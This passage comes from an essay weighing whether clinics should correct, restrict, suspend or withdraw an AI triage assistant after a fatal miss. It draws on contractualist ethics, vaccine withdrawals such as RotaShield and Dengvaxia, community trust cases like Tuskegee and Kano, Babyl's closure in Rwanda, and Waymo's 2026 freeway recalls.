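Without actual consent, the clinics can ask whether each patient would have a good reason to object. This approach comes from *contractualism*, a theory developed by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, on which a policy must be justifiable to every person it affects. Contractualists compare individual complaints and don't let many small benefits add up to outweigh one person's serious loss.

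The *ex ante* (before the event) and *ex post* (after the event) views differ on how to measure a person's complaint when nobody knows who will be harmed. On the *ex ante* view, the size of the complaint is the loss multiplied by the person's chance of suffering it. On the *ex post* view, whoever ends up losing has a complaint about the full loss, even if nobody could have identified them beforehand.

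In *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), Johann Frick defends the ex ante view. He imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would certainly save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying from the virus.

If every child received the second vaccine, about 1,000 would die. It is still the better choice for each child, because a 1-in-1,000 risk of death is less bad than certain paralysis in one leg. The ex ante view therefore favours it. The ex post view favours the first vaccine, because a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than a child left with a paralysed leg.

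Frick considers a third vaccine that would fully protect 999,000 children but would certainly fail for 1,000 others whom doctors can already identify by their genes. The expected number of deaths is the same as with the second vaccine, but those 1,000 children have no chance of benefiting, so the third vaccine is unacceptable on the ex ante view.

Critics doubt that this difference in knowledge matters so much. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a policy will seriously harm someone, we should count that person's complaint in full even if we don't yet know who they are. Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve make a related argument. Suppose a decision-maker would reject the second vaccine after learning which children would die, whoever they were. Then the decision-maker already has a reason to reject it, because learning the names would only confirm what is already certain.

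Frick replies that the ex post view would forbid too much. Air travel will eventually kill someone on the ground, and that person's loss is far greater than any one passenger's gain in convenience. If we always compared the two after the event, we would have to stop flying.

The ex ante view seems to have the opposite problem of allowing too much. A lottery that forced a few losers into deadly medical experiments might still improve everyone's prospects before the draw. Frick rules this out by requiring each later step of a policy to be justifiable too, given what people know by then, and nobody can justify the experiments to the victims once the lottery has picked them.

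This dispute matters less for the triage assistant than it might seem. On the ex ante view, a typical patient has no complaint, because before a consultation they are safer with the assistant than without it. On the ex post view, the child has the strongest possible complaint against keeping the assistant. But if the clinics withdraw it, another child will die because a nurse missed an emergency, and that child's complaint will be just as strong. Since the deaths are equally bad, these complaints give the clinics no reason to choose withdrawal, which would lead to more deaths.

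The two views would lead to different conclusions if the assistant's advantage were convenience. Suppose it missed 6 emergencies per 10,000 instead of 3 but saved each patient an hour. It would then miss 40 more emergencies a year than the old arrangement. Many patients might accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000 to save an hour, so the assistant could be acceptable under the ex ante view. Under the ex post view, it should not be used, because no one's saved hour matters as much as someone else's death.

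Both views support restricting the assistant if it misreads one description of an infant's breathing. Before anyone knew about the fault, infants described that way were among the patients who seemed to benefit. Once the clinics know these infants would be much safer with a nurse, they can't justify continuing to use the assistant for them by pointing to everyone else's lower risk.

### Who answers for a death

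A nurse who makes a fatal mistake can explain it, apologise and lose a licence. An AI system can't be held responsible in this way, and the people around it may each blame someone else. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of patients surveyed said the hospital should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% said the radiologist and 55% said the software's developer. Krügel, Ammeling and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,653 people in Germany for *Perceived responsibility in AI-supported medicine* and found that they tended to assign some moral responsibility to the AI itself.

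Patients often want one person to be responsible. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in that study accepted responsibility but pointed out that they don't control how the software works. According to UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), the physicians Parsons and Rodman argue that AI can't take responsibility for outcomes, however accurate it becomes, so doctors must.

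*Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* reports that when AI only advises, most legal experts still hold the professional responsible for the final decision. But a doctor's independence may be limited in practice. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who reject AI's advice may be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. If a doctor follows the advice out of fear of being sued, the doctor can be blamed for a mistake, but having a doctor make the final decision does little to protect patients.

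It is better to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. The American Medical Association has proposed separate duties for physicians, developers and health care organisations (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). The clinics' contract could make the developer pay for faults in the software and the clinics pay for misusing it. It could also name a manager to investigate each death and explain it to the family.

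Sometimes nobody will be able to prove who was at fault. *Diffused responsibility* proposes places where patients can complain and have their harm recognised, and risk pooling, in which several parties share the cost of harm. Suppose one in ten of the assistant's 120 yearly misses is fatal. The pool could pay $500,000 for each of the 12 deaths without requiring the families to prove that a nurse would have done better. This would cost $6 million a year, or $15 per consultation.

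A lack of accountability is therefore mainly a reason to make someone accountable. Like the concealment in the Cruise case, it can justify a suspension but rarely a permanent withdrawal. If the developer refuses to accept responsibility even for faults it could have prevented, the clinics cannot force it to fix them, but a new contract could solve the problem.

### Shared faults and the pressure to repair

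Two of the Swedish women gave a more specific reason for judging AI strictly. They said one radiologist might miss a few cancers in a day, but an error in AI could be catastrophic because it would repeat. The clinics can include this danger in their estimate of the assistant's benefit. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update raises the miss rate from 3 to 100 per 10,000 and nobody notices for a month. That month would bring about 320 extra missed emergencies, so a 1% chance of it reduces the assistant's expected advantage from 80 to about 77 a year. If the chance were above 25%, the old arrangement would be better.

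The clinics may reasonably care about more than the average, because 320 misses in a month could overwhelm local hospitals. They can reduce this risk by testing each update and releasing it to a few clinics first. Penalizing every ordinary miss more heavily would not make a bad update less likely, and it would count the same risk twice.

Tolerating a machine's errors may also weaken the pressure to fix them. If the clinics respond to every death by pointing out that the assistant does better than the nurses on average, its developer has little reason to improve it. Anger at the errors can help maintain that pressure. In *Beneficial Betrayal Aversion*, Aimone and Houser (2011) studied games in which one player hands over money and hopes the other will return a share. Groups that included people averse to betrayal cooperated more and earned more. Aimone and colleagues explain that when the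 experimenters shielded players from learning whether a particular partner had betrayed them, partners cheated more often and trust fell sharply.

The players in those games chose whether to cheat. A developer doesn't choose which emergencies the assistant will miss at random, but it does choose whether to repair a known fault. Withdrawing the assistant after any publicised death would punish bad luck as severely as neglect and give the developer a reason to keep deaths quiet. It would be better for the clinics to set a deadline for repairing each known fault and reduce the developer's fee if the repair is late. They could also require a lower overall miss rate when they renew the contract.

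Regulators took a similar approach in the 1990s, when air bags killed some children and small adults. The US road safety agency let carmakers fit less forceful air bags and allowed some owners to install an off switch, but it still required air bags in new cars.

### What each argument supports

Most of these arguments concern what the clinics and the developer owe patients, which they can usually provide while the assistant stays in use.

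| Reason for a stricter standard | Usual response | When it could justify stopping the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| It harms patients whom nurses would have spared | Compensate them, and exclude any group at higher risk | It harms many such patients, and avoiding those harms matters much more than preventing others |
| Patients did not agree to it | Tell them and offer a nurse | It puts people at extra risk who gain nothing and can't avoid it |
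| Nobody answers for its mistakes | Name a responsible person and set up a compensation fund | The developer conceals evidence or refuses responsibility, in which case suspension is enough until that changes |
| One fault can harm many patients | Test updates and release them gradually | The expected harm from such faults is greater than the assistant's yearly benefit |
| Tolerance weakens the pressure to improve | Set deadlines for repairs, with penalties | The developer leaves a serious fault unrepaired and the clinics can't exclude the patients it affects |

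## Trust and consent in underserved communities

Suppose one of the clinics serves a remote district with 40,000 consultations a year, and half of its patients would get no consultation without the assistant. At the rates used so far, the assistant misses 12 emergencies a year there. Without it, about 50 emergencies would be missed, 40 of them among people who got no consultation. In a city with the same number of consultations, where everyone could see a nurse instead, 20 would be missed. Removing the assistant would therefore lead to about 38 more missed emergencies a year in the district, but only 8 more in the city.

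People in the district may also have more reason to doubt the clinics' figures, particularly if doctors or officials have deceived them before. If the clinics keep the assistant after a child's death, residents may suspect that someone is testing a dangerous product on them because they are poor. If the clinics withdraw it, residents may feel abandoned, or conclude that it was dangerous all along.

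Distrust can also affect whether removing the assistant reduces missed emergencies. Suppose keeping it alarms some patients so much that they stop seeking care, and that these patients face a rate of 20 missed emergencies per 10,000. Removal would lead to fewer missed emergencies only if more than about 56% of the district's patients stopped seeking care for this reason. The threshold would be lower if parents also lost confidence in other care, such as vaccination.

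### RotaShield

In August 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, the first vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea in small children. By early July 1999, doctors and others had reported 15 vaccinated infants with intussusception, a blockage caused by the bowel folding in on itself. CDC's *Withdrawal of Rotavirus Vaccine Recommendation* recounts that the agency advised parents to postpone vaccination until at least November, and that the manufacturer, Wyeth, stopped distributing the vaccine.

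In trials before approval, according to CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception*, 5 of 10,054 infants who received one of several candidate vaccines had an intussusception, compared with 1 of 4,633 who received a placebo. Chance could easily explain that difference. After the 15 reports, investigators found that the risk was 20 to 30 times the normal level in the two weeks after the first dose and 3 to 7 times after the second. Because the condition is so rare in any two weeks, this came to one or two extra cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. In October 1999 Wyeth withdrew RotaShield, and the CDC's advisory committee stopped recommending it.

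Even in the United States, withdrawal was not clearly the better choice on the numbers. Vaccinating all of the roughly 4 million babies born each year would have caused 400 to 800 extra cases of intussusception. Rotavirus was putting more than 50,000 American children in hospital each year and killing 20 to 40, and the vaccine had prevented almost all such admissions in trials. Doctors can often undo an intussusception with an enema of air or fluid, and almost all children recover if treated promptly.

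The CDC cited the seriousness of intussusception and the belief that oral rehydration, a drink of water, sugar and salts, could prevent most of the severe complications of rotavirus. Schwartz (2012) read the committee's transcripts, interviewed six former officials and advisers, and found another reason. Several unrelated vaccine scares were under way, and officials wanted to protect public confidence in vaccination as a whole.

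The balance of risks and benefits was very different in Africa and Asia, where rotavirus killed about 500,000 young children a year. The CDC acknowledged that the committee's decision "may not be applicable to other settings". In February 2000 the World Health Organization held a meeting on rotavirus vaccines, including RotaShield, for developing countries, according to MIT Technology Review. But no developing country adopted RotaShield. Schwartz found that the Americans had foreseen but not intended these consequences abroad.

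A later model suggests what poorer countries gave up when RotaShield was withdrawn. *Issues in pediatric vaccine-preventable diseases in low- to middle-income countries* describes an estimate for 9.5 million children born in 14 Latin American countries. A newer rotavirus vaccine would prevent about 4,100 deaths in their first year and could cause 172 hospital admissions and 10 deaths from intussusception. If the same share of RotaShield's intussusception cases had been fatal, it would have caused about 55 to 110 deaths. If it had also worked as well as the newer vaccine, it would have prevented roughly 40 to 75 deaths for each one it caused.

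Two replacements, Rotarix and RotaTeq, arrived in 2006, seven years after the withdrawal. Because of RotaShield, their manufacturers had tested each in a trial of more than 60,000 infants. If half the infants in a trial of 60,000 receive a vaccine that harms 1 in 10,000, only about three extra cases are expected, so a much smaller trial could miss the risk. Both new vaccines also turned out to cause intussusception, but this time health authorities kept recommending them. *Global Experience With Rotavirus Vaccines* puts the risk at 1 to 6 extra cases per 100,000 infants in several high- and middle-income countries, and reports no significant increase in seven African countries.

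Bhan and Green (2011), in *Balancing safety, efficacy and cost*, consider the withdrawal of RotaShield prudent for the United States but say that the failure to test and use it in developing countries may have led to millions of deaths. This probably overstates the harm of the withdrawal. Seven years at 500,000 deaths a year is 3.5 million, but RotaShield could have prevented all of them only if it had reached every child and always worked, and rotavirus vaccines work less well in poor countries. Bhan and Green also report that by July 2011, five years after the replacements arrived, no low-income country had added them to its vaccination programme. Many of these countries would probably have waited years for RotaShield too, if only because of its price.

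### The double-standard dispute

Some people object to offering a poor country a product that a rich one has rejected. If RotaShield was too dangerous for American infants, giving it to Indian infants seems to treat their lives as worth less. It also lets the rich country collect the safety data while Indian infants bear the risk.

Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected to a trial in India that gave some infants a placebo when two effective rotavirus vaccines already existed. It said that nobody would have permitted such a trial in the United States, and called for a single international standard. The same argument arose in February 2026 over a US-funded trial in Guinea-Bissau, where researchers planned to vaccinate 14,000 newborns against hepatitis B either at birth or at six weeks. The country currently gives the first dose at six weeks and can't afford to switch to a birth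 dose until 2028, so a defender could say that no child would get less than usual. *WHO slams US-funded newborn vaccine trial as "unethical"* reports that the WHO disagreed, writing that "Exploiting scarcity is not ethical".

Bhan and Green defend different decisions in different countries. They would accept a vaccine that harms some children if there is evidence that it works in real conditions and no morally better way to achieve the same goal. Their example is oral polio vaccine, which occasionally causes paralysis but was the main vaccine in India's polio campaigns. In their view, refusing RotaShield to a country with thousands of rotavirus deaths would impose American priorities on its children.

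The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In 2000 nobody had a safer rotavirus vaccine to offer, but the researchers in India and Guinea-Bissau could have given every child in their trials the better treatment. Both complaints can rest on the same test, which is whether the child would do better with this product than with the best alternative someone could provide. RotaShield would have passed that test in 2000 in a country with many rotavirus deaths, but it would fail once a safer vaccine was available and affordable.

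Price makes the test harder to apply. Suppose the developer sells rich clinics a new version of the assistant that misses 2 emergencies per 10,000 consultations, and offers poor clinics the old one, which misses 3, at a third of the price. Among patients who would otherwise get no consultation, 10,000 consultations with the new version would prevent 18 missed emergencies. The same budget would buy 30,000 consultations with the old version, which would prevent 51. The poor clinics should take the old version if those are the only offers. But the developer sets the prices, and extra copies of software cost far less to make than extra doses of vaccine. If the developer could sell the new version at the lower price and still cover its costs, it would be exploiting scarcity too.

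Critics of a double standard are also right that the same failure can do more damage in a poor area. The Latin American model had 10 deaths for 172 hospital admissions, although almost all children recover with prompt treatment. A child whom the assistant wrongly sends home is in more danger if the nearest hospital is four hours away. Clinics in the district therefore need local figures for the assistant's harms as well as its benefits.

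### Dengvaxia

In April 2016 the Philippine health department began giving Dengvaxia, Sanofi's dengue vaccine, to schoolchildren aged 9 to 14 in the worst-affected regions. More than 800,000 received it. In November 2017 Sanofi disclosed that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never had the disease. Dengue is often worse the second time, and scientists think the vaccine can act like a first infection.

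The vaccine still protected children who had already had dengue, and in these regions that was probably most of them. But the programme had not tested the children's blood beforehand, so parents could not tell whether it had protected or endangered their child. Nobody could undo the vaccination either. The government halted the programme, and the scare quickly became a political fight in which news reports were often divisive or wrong, according to *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*.

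In 2015 the Philippines was among the ten countries with the most confidence in vaccines. Heidi Larson and colleagues repeated their 2015 survey in 2018 and found that the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines are important had fallen from 93% to 32%, and the share who strongly agreed that they are safe had fallen from 82% to 21%. A later study of 149 countries, *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake*, found that confidence then recovered, but not to its 2015 level. Two surveys three years apart can't show how much of the fall resulted from the risk itself, the halt or the political fight. Still, the fall was far greater than any change in general confidence after the Johnson & Johnson pause.

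Researchers disagree about how much the scare contributed to later outbreaks of measles and polio. *Scared, powerless, insulted and embarrassed*, a study of parents and other caregivers in Cavite province, attributes the outbreaks to the fall in vaccination that followed the scare. But measles vaccination had been declining for years before Sanofi's November 2017 announcement about Dengvaxia. *Misinformation, infighting, backlash, and an 'endless' recovery*, which draws on policymakers' accounts, also describes long-standing supply problems and shortages of health workers. The scare probably made the outbreaks worse, but these studies don't show by how much. Researchers could learn more by comparing children who were due for a measles dose just before and just after the announcement, in regions with and without the dengue programme.

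Distrust also spread to vaccines developed later. At a 2025 meeting of dengue specialists, the Singaporean doctor Hoe Nam Leong said that the Dengvaxia scare had reduced the uptake of COVID-19 vaccines in the Philippines and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. He also said that nobody had properly evaluated many of the children's deaths, according to *Proceedings of the second annual dengue endgame summit*. Without those evaluations, families whose children died after vaccination could not find out whether Dengvaxia was responsible, and health officials could not refute false claims.

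### The drug trial and the polio boycott in Kano

In 1996, during a meningitis epidemic, Pfizer tested a new antibiotic, Trovan, in Kano in northern Nigeria. *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?* reports that 100 children received Trovan and 100 received ceftriaxone, the standard treatment. Five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone.

Those numbers are not evidence that Trovan was deadlier than the standard drug. But the main complaint was that Pfizer had experimented on sick children without proper permission, which survival rates can't disprove. A Nigerian government panel later called the experiment an "illegal trial of an unregistered drug", according to *The Washington Post*, which had seen the panel's secret report. The newspaper also alleged that the team had kept at least one child on Trovan when she was clearly not improving.

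In 2003 five northern Nigerian states boycotted the polio vaccine after rumours that it caused infertility or contained HIV. One of the boycott's leaders said that Pfizer had treated local people as "guinea pigs", and that both the health ministry and UN agencies had allowed it. A farmer in Kano said, "Our government does not have our interests at heart." *Controversial Ebola vaccine trials in Ghana* quotes them both and reports that Pfizer agreed in 2009 to pay the state of Kano $75 million, 13 years after its trial there and six years after the boycott began.

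The Trovan trial was only one cause of the polio vaccine boycott in northern Nigeria. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) emphasises local politics and prominent men whose views outsiders misunderstood or underestimated. Other researchers point to tension between the mainly Muslim north and a president from the south, and to the American "war on terror". In the 1980s the government had also adopted a policy of no more than four children per woman, which made the rumour that the vaccine caused infertility easier to believe. Catholic bishops in Kenya called for a polio vaccine boycott over a similar rumour in 2015, but their call failed. The paper *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops affect the polio vaccination coverage in Kenya in 2015?* attributes the difference partly to the Trovan trial and partly to northern Nigerians' low use of modern health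 services.

Kano suspended vaccination the longest, for about a year. More assurances from the organisations that local leaders already suspected did not persuade them. Kano resumed vaccination in 2004 with vaccine from Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country whose manufacturer the leaders were willing to trust.

### The Tuskegee disclosure

From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service followed 399 black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the untreated disease progressed. Doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood" and withheld penicillin after it became the standard cure. By the time a journalist exposed the study, 28 men had died directly of syphilis and 40 of the men's wives had caught it, according to *Minority Participation in Health Research* (2005).

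Alsan and Wanamaker (2016), in *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, tried to measure how the 1972 disclosure of the Tuskegee study affected the health of people outside the study. They expected the strongest effect on people who most resembled the victims, so they compared older black men with white men and with black women, before and after the disclosure, at different distances from Tuskegee. If black men's health worsened relative to the other groups after the disclosure, and worsened more near Tuskegee, the disclosure was a possible cause.

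Alsan and Wanamaker found that for each standard deviation closer to Tuskegee, black men saw a doctor outside hospital about 1.3 fewer times a year relative to white men, and their death rate rose by about 3.6%. They estimate that the disclosure of the Tuskegee study cut black men's life expectancy at age 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between black and white men in 1980. They found no such pattern when they compared white men with white women. When they replaced Tuskegee with other places, the result was weaker in at least 92% of cases.

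The economist Robert Kaestner re-examined the question in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment* (2024). He agrees that the experiment could plausibly have caused mistrust, but says that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on unsupported assumptions and faulty methods, and that no credible evidence shows the experiment raised black men's death rate.

The figure of 1.4 years needs caution even without his critique. Alsan and Wanamaker's method removes any change that affected black men equally across the country, so it detects only differences by distance from Tuskegee. Estimating a national loss from those differences requires a further assumption about men who lived far away. Something else that harmed older black men near Tuskegee after 1972 could also have produced the pattern, although controlling for local unemployment and imprisonment made little difference. The effect on trust is easier to believe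 than the exact number of years.

The clinics should ask people in the district what worries them, because the answer may be a recent insult at the clinic or the bus fare. They should not assume that every black patient distrusts medicine because of Tuskegee. *Minority Participation in Health Research* questions the common belief that minorities are less willing to join medical studies.

### When Babylon's Rwandan service closed

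There is little evidence about what happens when a poor community loses an AI health service. The closest case is Babyl, the Rwandan arm of the British company Babylon Health. It used chatbots to assess patients' symptoms and arranged remote consultations with doctors. *Digital Primary Health in Rwanda* (Humuza, 2026) reports that Babyl had enrolled 2 million people by August 2020, about half of whom had used it. Later press reports put the number of users at 2.5 or 2.8 million.

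Babyl closed in September 2023. Humuza says it halted "for system redesign", but press reports link the closure to the financial collapse of its parent company, whose US business had filed for bankruptcy in August. Rwanda had signed a ten-year partnership with Babyl. According to The EastAfrican's *UK firm Babylon's woes impact Rwandan healthcare*, the health ministry was still negotiating to keep the service running as the parent company failed.

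No published study appears to have followed Babyl's users after the closure. Humuza's team spoke to 192 people between October 2022 and January 2023, before the closure was announced, and did not measure health outcomes. ICTworks, a website about technology in international development, says a fifth of Rwanda's population lost access "overnight", but that figure counts everyone who had registered, including people who had never had a consultation.

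In interviews, users said Babyl saved them a journey and a wait at the health centre. It did not cover children or chronic diseases such as diabetes, and patients still had to collect their medicine in person, so many were already visiting health centres. Without Babyl, some users probably went back to queuing there, and others may have gone without care. Health centre staff had never been able to see Babyl's consultation records, which would have made it harder for them to take over its patients.

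Researchers could still fill some of this gap by checking whether visits or late-stage illness rose more after September 2023 at health centres where many patients had used Babyl than at those where few had. They can't use the Kenyan trial of Penda's tool for this, because all its patients saw a clinician.

Babyl's closure was also unrelated to a publicised death. There appears to be no study of how a poor community reacts when someone keeps or withdraws an AI system after a vivid failure. The vaccine cases are the best available guide, but they may exaggerate the danger of distrust. Governments often give vaccines to healthy children in mass campaigns, whereas people consult the assistant when they are already worried.

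### Whom to consult

The clinics should consult people before deciding whether to withdraw the system, including those who would lose their only source of advice. Natalizumab patients could speak at a public hearing, but people in the remote district may not know that anyone is considering withdrawal.

Humuza's team spoke separately to current users, people who had stopped using Babyl, people who had registered but never used it, and people who had never registered. The clinics could do the same, because current users are the people most likely to trust the assistant, and those who left can explain why. A telephone survey alone would miss some of the people the clinics most need to hear from. Of the 40 people in Humuza's study who had never registered, 13 had no phone of their own, compared with 2 of the 40 current users.

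Surveying a random sample of 400 people would show, to within about 5 percentage points, what share want to keep the assistant. The clinics should also talk to local health workers, because patients notice when those workers have doubts. Humuza found that in Rwanda, staff scepticism about remote diagnosis made patients more sceptical too. The clinics should meet religious leaders, local politicians and the assistant's loudest critics early, before rumours become accepted. If the child's parents want to take part, the clinics should include them without asking them to speak for everyone else.

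### What to tell people

People can't judge the assistant from a statement that it is "safe" or "better on average". The clinics should give the same kind of number for each option, in the local language and out loud for people who can't read:

| For every 10,000 consultations or people needing advice | Missed emergencies |
|---|---|
| With the assistant | About 3, but possibly 2 to 5 |
| With a nurse | About 5 |
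| With no consultation | About 20, which is a rough estimate |

If a village has 2,000 consultations a year and half of its patients could not reach a nurse, the clinics could say that they expect about 3 missed emergencies over five years with the assistant and 12 or 13 without it. They should add that a missed emergency can be fatal, and that the trial included too few small children to show how safe the assistant is for them.

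People also need to know how the child died, what the clinics have changed since, who profits from the assistant and who paid for the trial. If a richer city has stopped using it, residents should hear this from the clinics first, along with the reason. The city may have enough nurses, but residents who learn of its decision from the news will probably assume it found the assistant dangerous.

The clinics should not describe continued use of the assistant as ordinary care if they are also running an experiment. Randomly assigning patients to the assistant or a nurse is research and needs an ethics review and the patients' agreement, while counting missed emergencies to keep patients safe is part of running the service.

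### How to settle disagreement

Residents will probably not all agree, and often they don't have to, because the clinics can let each patient choose between the assistant and a nurse. If a tenth of the district's patients chose a nurse, there would be 4,000 nurse consultations a year. At ten minutes each, they would take about 670 hours, less than half of one nurse's working year. Patients' agreement to use the assistant would mean little if their only alternative were no consultation at all.

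Some disputes are about facts, such as whether the miss rate is really 3. The clinics could let the sceptics choose the expert who checks it, pay that expert from a fund the developer doesn't control, and promise in advance to publish the result. Residents may accept an unwelcome finding from an expert they picked, just as Kano's leaders accepted a vaccine from a source they trusted.

Other disputes are about values. Suppose that 60% of residents understand the figures and still want the assistant gone. Withdrawing it would respect the majority but take away the only advice available to some of the other 40%. Since residents who object can refuse to use the assistant, their objection is a weak reason to deny it to others. The majority's case would be stronger if the assistant were taking money from a nursing service that everyone preferred. In that case, the clinics should ask residents how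 to spend the money, and keep the assistant running until any new nurses start work.

Someone still has to make the final decision. The clinics should name that person before the consultation begins, publish the reasons for the decision and the best objections to it afterwards, and let residents appeal to someone outside the clinics and the developer. If the clinics have made up their minds before consulting, the consultation is worse than none, because residents will remember it the next time somebody asks for their trust.

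### What the clinics owe the family

The clinics should explain the death to the child's parents in person, in their own language, and give them the child's records. If the investigators don't know why the assistant failed, they should say so. Families in the Philippines needed a proper examination of each death, including those the vaccine had not caused.

The apology and the money should come quickly. Pfizer's settlement with Kano took 13 years, and no US president apologised for the Tuskegee study until 1997, 25 years after its exposure. The clinics could pay funeral costs and an initial sum within weeks, without requiring the parents to prove fault or give up their right to sue. They should never make payment depend on the parents' silence, because other residents would have good reason to see that as a cover-up.

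The parents should hear about the decision before it becomes public. If the clinics keep the assistant, they can explain that more children would die without it, but they should not tell the parents that this makes their child's death acceptable. They can also describe what they have changed, and offer the parents a chance to question the investigators and check later that the changes were made.

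## Choosing between correction, restriction, suspension and withdrawal

Once the clinics know roughly why the assistant failed, how often it fails and what patients would use instead, they should look for the narrowest response that removes the danger. A broader one would send patients back to an arrangement that misses more emergencies.

### Ways to limit a system

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, describe five kinds of measure that a developer can apply to an AI model after releasing it:

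| Measure | What the developer does | In the triage example |
|---|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Blocks some users, or admits only those on an approved list | Nurses see all children under five |
| Access frequency limits | Caps the number of prompts, users or applications | The assistant sees only as many patients as nurses can check |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filters answers or removes functions | The assistant can no longer send home anyone with breathing trouble |
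| Use case restrictions | Bans high-stakes uses or narrows the model to one task | The assistant books appointments but no longer judges urgency |
| Shutdown | Takes the model off the market, destroys it, or bars its return until an independent reviewer approves | Nurses see everyone |

Developers can combine these measures. For example, a company could limit how many prompts its customers can send each hour but exempt approved customers such as emergency services.

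The measures are listed roughly from mild to severe, but a mild measure can still be the wrong one. Suppose the clinics respond to the child's death by halving the number of patients the assistant sees. The assistant would then miss 60 emergencies a year and the alternative would miss 100 among the other half, so missed emergencies would rise from 120 to 160. Patients who still used the assistant would also remain exposed to any fault. Limiting how often the assistant is used makes more sense against deliberate misuse, or when nurses have so much advice to approve that they approve it unread.

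O'Brien and colleagues wrote about catastrophic dangers, such as a model that helps someone design a pathogen, and they want an "extremely high bar" for bringing such a model back. The clinics need a different standard, because patients also die when the assistant is off. The measures also depend on the developer controlling access to the model. If the clinics run a downloaded model on their own computers, they have to switch it off themselves.

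### Matching the response to the cause

The five possible findings about the child's death call for different responses, and the clinics also need a plan in case they find no cause:

| Finding | First response | If that doesn't work |
|---|---|---|
| Residual error | No change | Not applicable |
| Systematic fault | Exclude the affected patients while the developer repairs it | Keep the exclusion |
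| Fault introduced by an update | Restore the previous version | Suspend the assistant if the new version is worse than the alternative |
| Use outside the intended purpose | Limit the assistant to the patients it was tested on | Keep the limit until a trial covers the others |
| Failure of the human check | Give nurses fewer cases and more time for each | Suspend the assistant if it is worse than the alternative without the check |
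| No cause found | Compare the current miss rate with the alternative's | Suspend the assistant if its rate is higher |

When a fault is systematic, excluding the affected cases from the system often adds very little work. In the earlier example of infants with breathing trouble, nurses would see about four more patients a week, which would prevent 33 missed emergencies a year. The clinics can do this on the first day, while a repair may take months.

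A restriction works only if it covers every situation in which the fault appears. On 20 April 2026, an empty car belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, detected a flooded stretch of road, slowed down and drove on. According to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*, the company restricted its cars that same day to keep them off faster roads that might flood, and started work on a permanent fix. About a month later, flash floods in Atlanta held up several of its cars, and Waymo paused service there.

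### When only withdrawal will do

A restriction can't help if the clinics don't know which patients to exclude. Suppose the assistant now misses 7 emergencies per 10,000 consultations, engineers can't find a pattern, and repeated repairs have failed. The clinics should withdraw it, because the alternative misses only 5. But if the assistant missed 4 per 10,000 for reasons nobody understood, it would still be better than the alternative. An unexplained fault justifies withdrawal only when the system does net harm, or when there is a serious chance that it does.

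Withdrawal can also be right when the clinics can't trust what the developer tells them. The clinics should first suspend the assistant and ask for direct access to its records, as regulators could have done with Cruise. They may also be able to check its miss rate by matching consultations to hospital admissions. If the developer refuses access and the clinics have no other way to check, they have no basis to think the assistant is better than the nurses.

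The third reason for withdrawal is that patients have an equally good alternative. Rofecoxib was hard to defend because patients could take other painkillers. If a rival assistant also misses 3 emergencies per 10,000, withdrawing the first does almost no lasting harm, so even a modest doubt about its safety justifies the switch.

But if the miss rate doubled for the first month because staff were unfamiliar with the rival, switching would cause 10 extra missed emergencies. A rival with an equal miss rate would never make up for them, so the clinics would need some other reason to switch, such as a fault the first developer had failed to repair. They should also check that the rival's miss rate really is equal, because a trial as small as the assistant's would leave it very uncertain.

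### Waymo's freeway service

Waymo's experience in 2026 shows how a company and a regulator can move from one response to another. The company began offering freeway trips in California in November 2025. On 11 April 2026, one of its cars in the Phoenix area drove past ramp-closure signs and into a construction zone. Waymo cars there did the same five times on 19 April, according to The Washington Times (2026).

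According to FOX Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the problem in late April. Parks reports in *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* that the committee responded to the Phoenix incidents by suspending freeway driving in that city. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of closed lanes. The next day the company suspended freeway service everywhere but kept operating on city streets.

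A restriction to one city makes sense if the cause is local, such as an unusual kind of sign. But Waymo's cars in other cities ran similar software, so after the sixth incident the company could reasonably have kept its cars away from freeway construction in every city, at least until engineers knew the cause.

On 8 June Waymo decided to recall the software. It told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, that its cars could enter construction zones and "drive at speed" there, either because they failed to recognise the zone or because they gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo began updating them on 16 June, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the recall record. Waymo gradually resumed freeway rides from late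 July.

On 5 November three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a Waymo car tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

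On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. A DMV spokesman said the freeway service was an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". The DMV also said the company's earlier corrective actions had not stopped the incursions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

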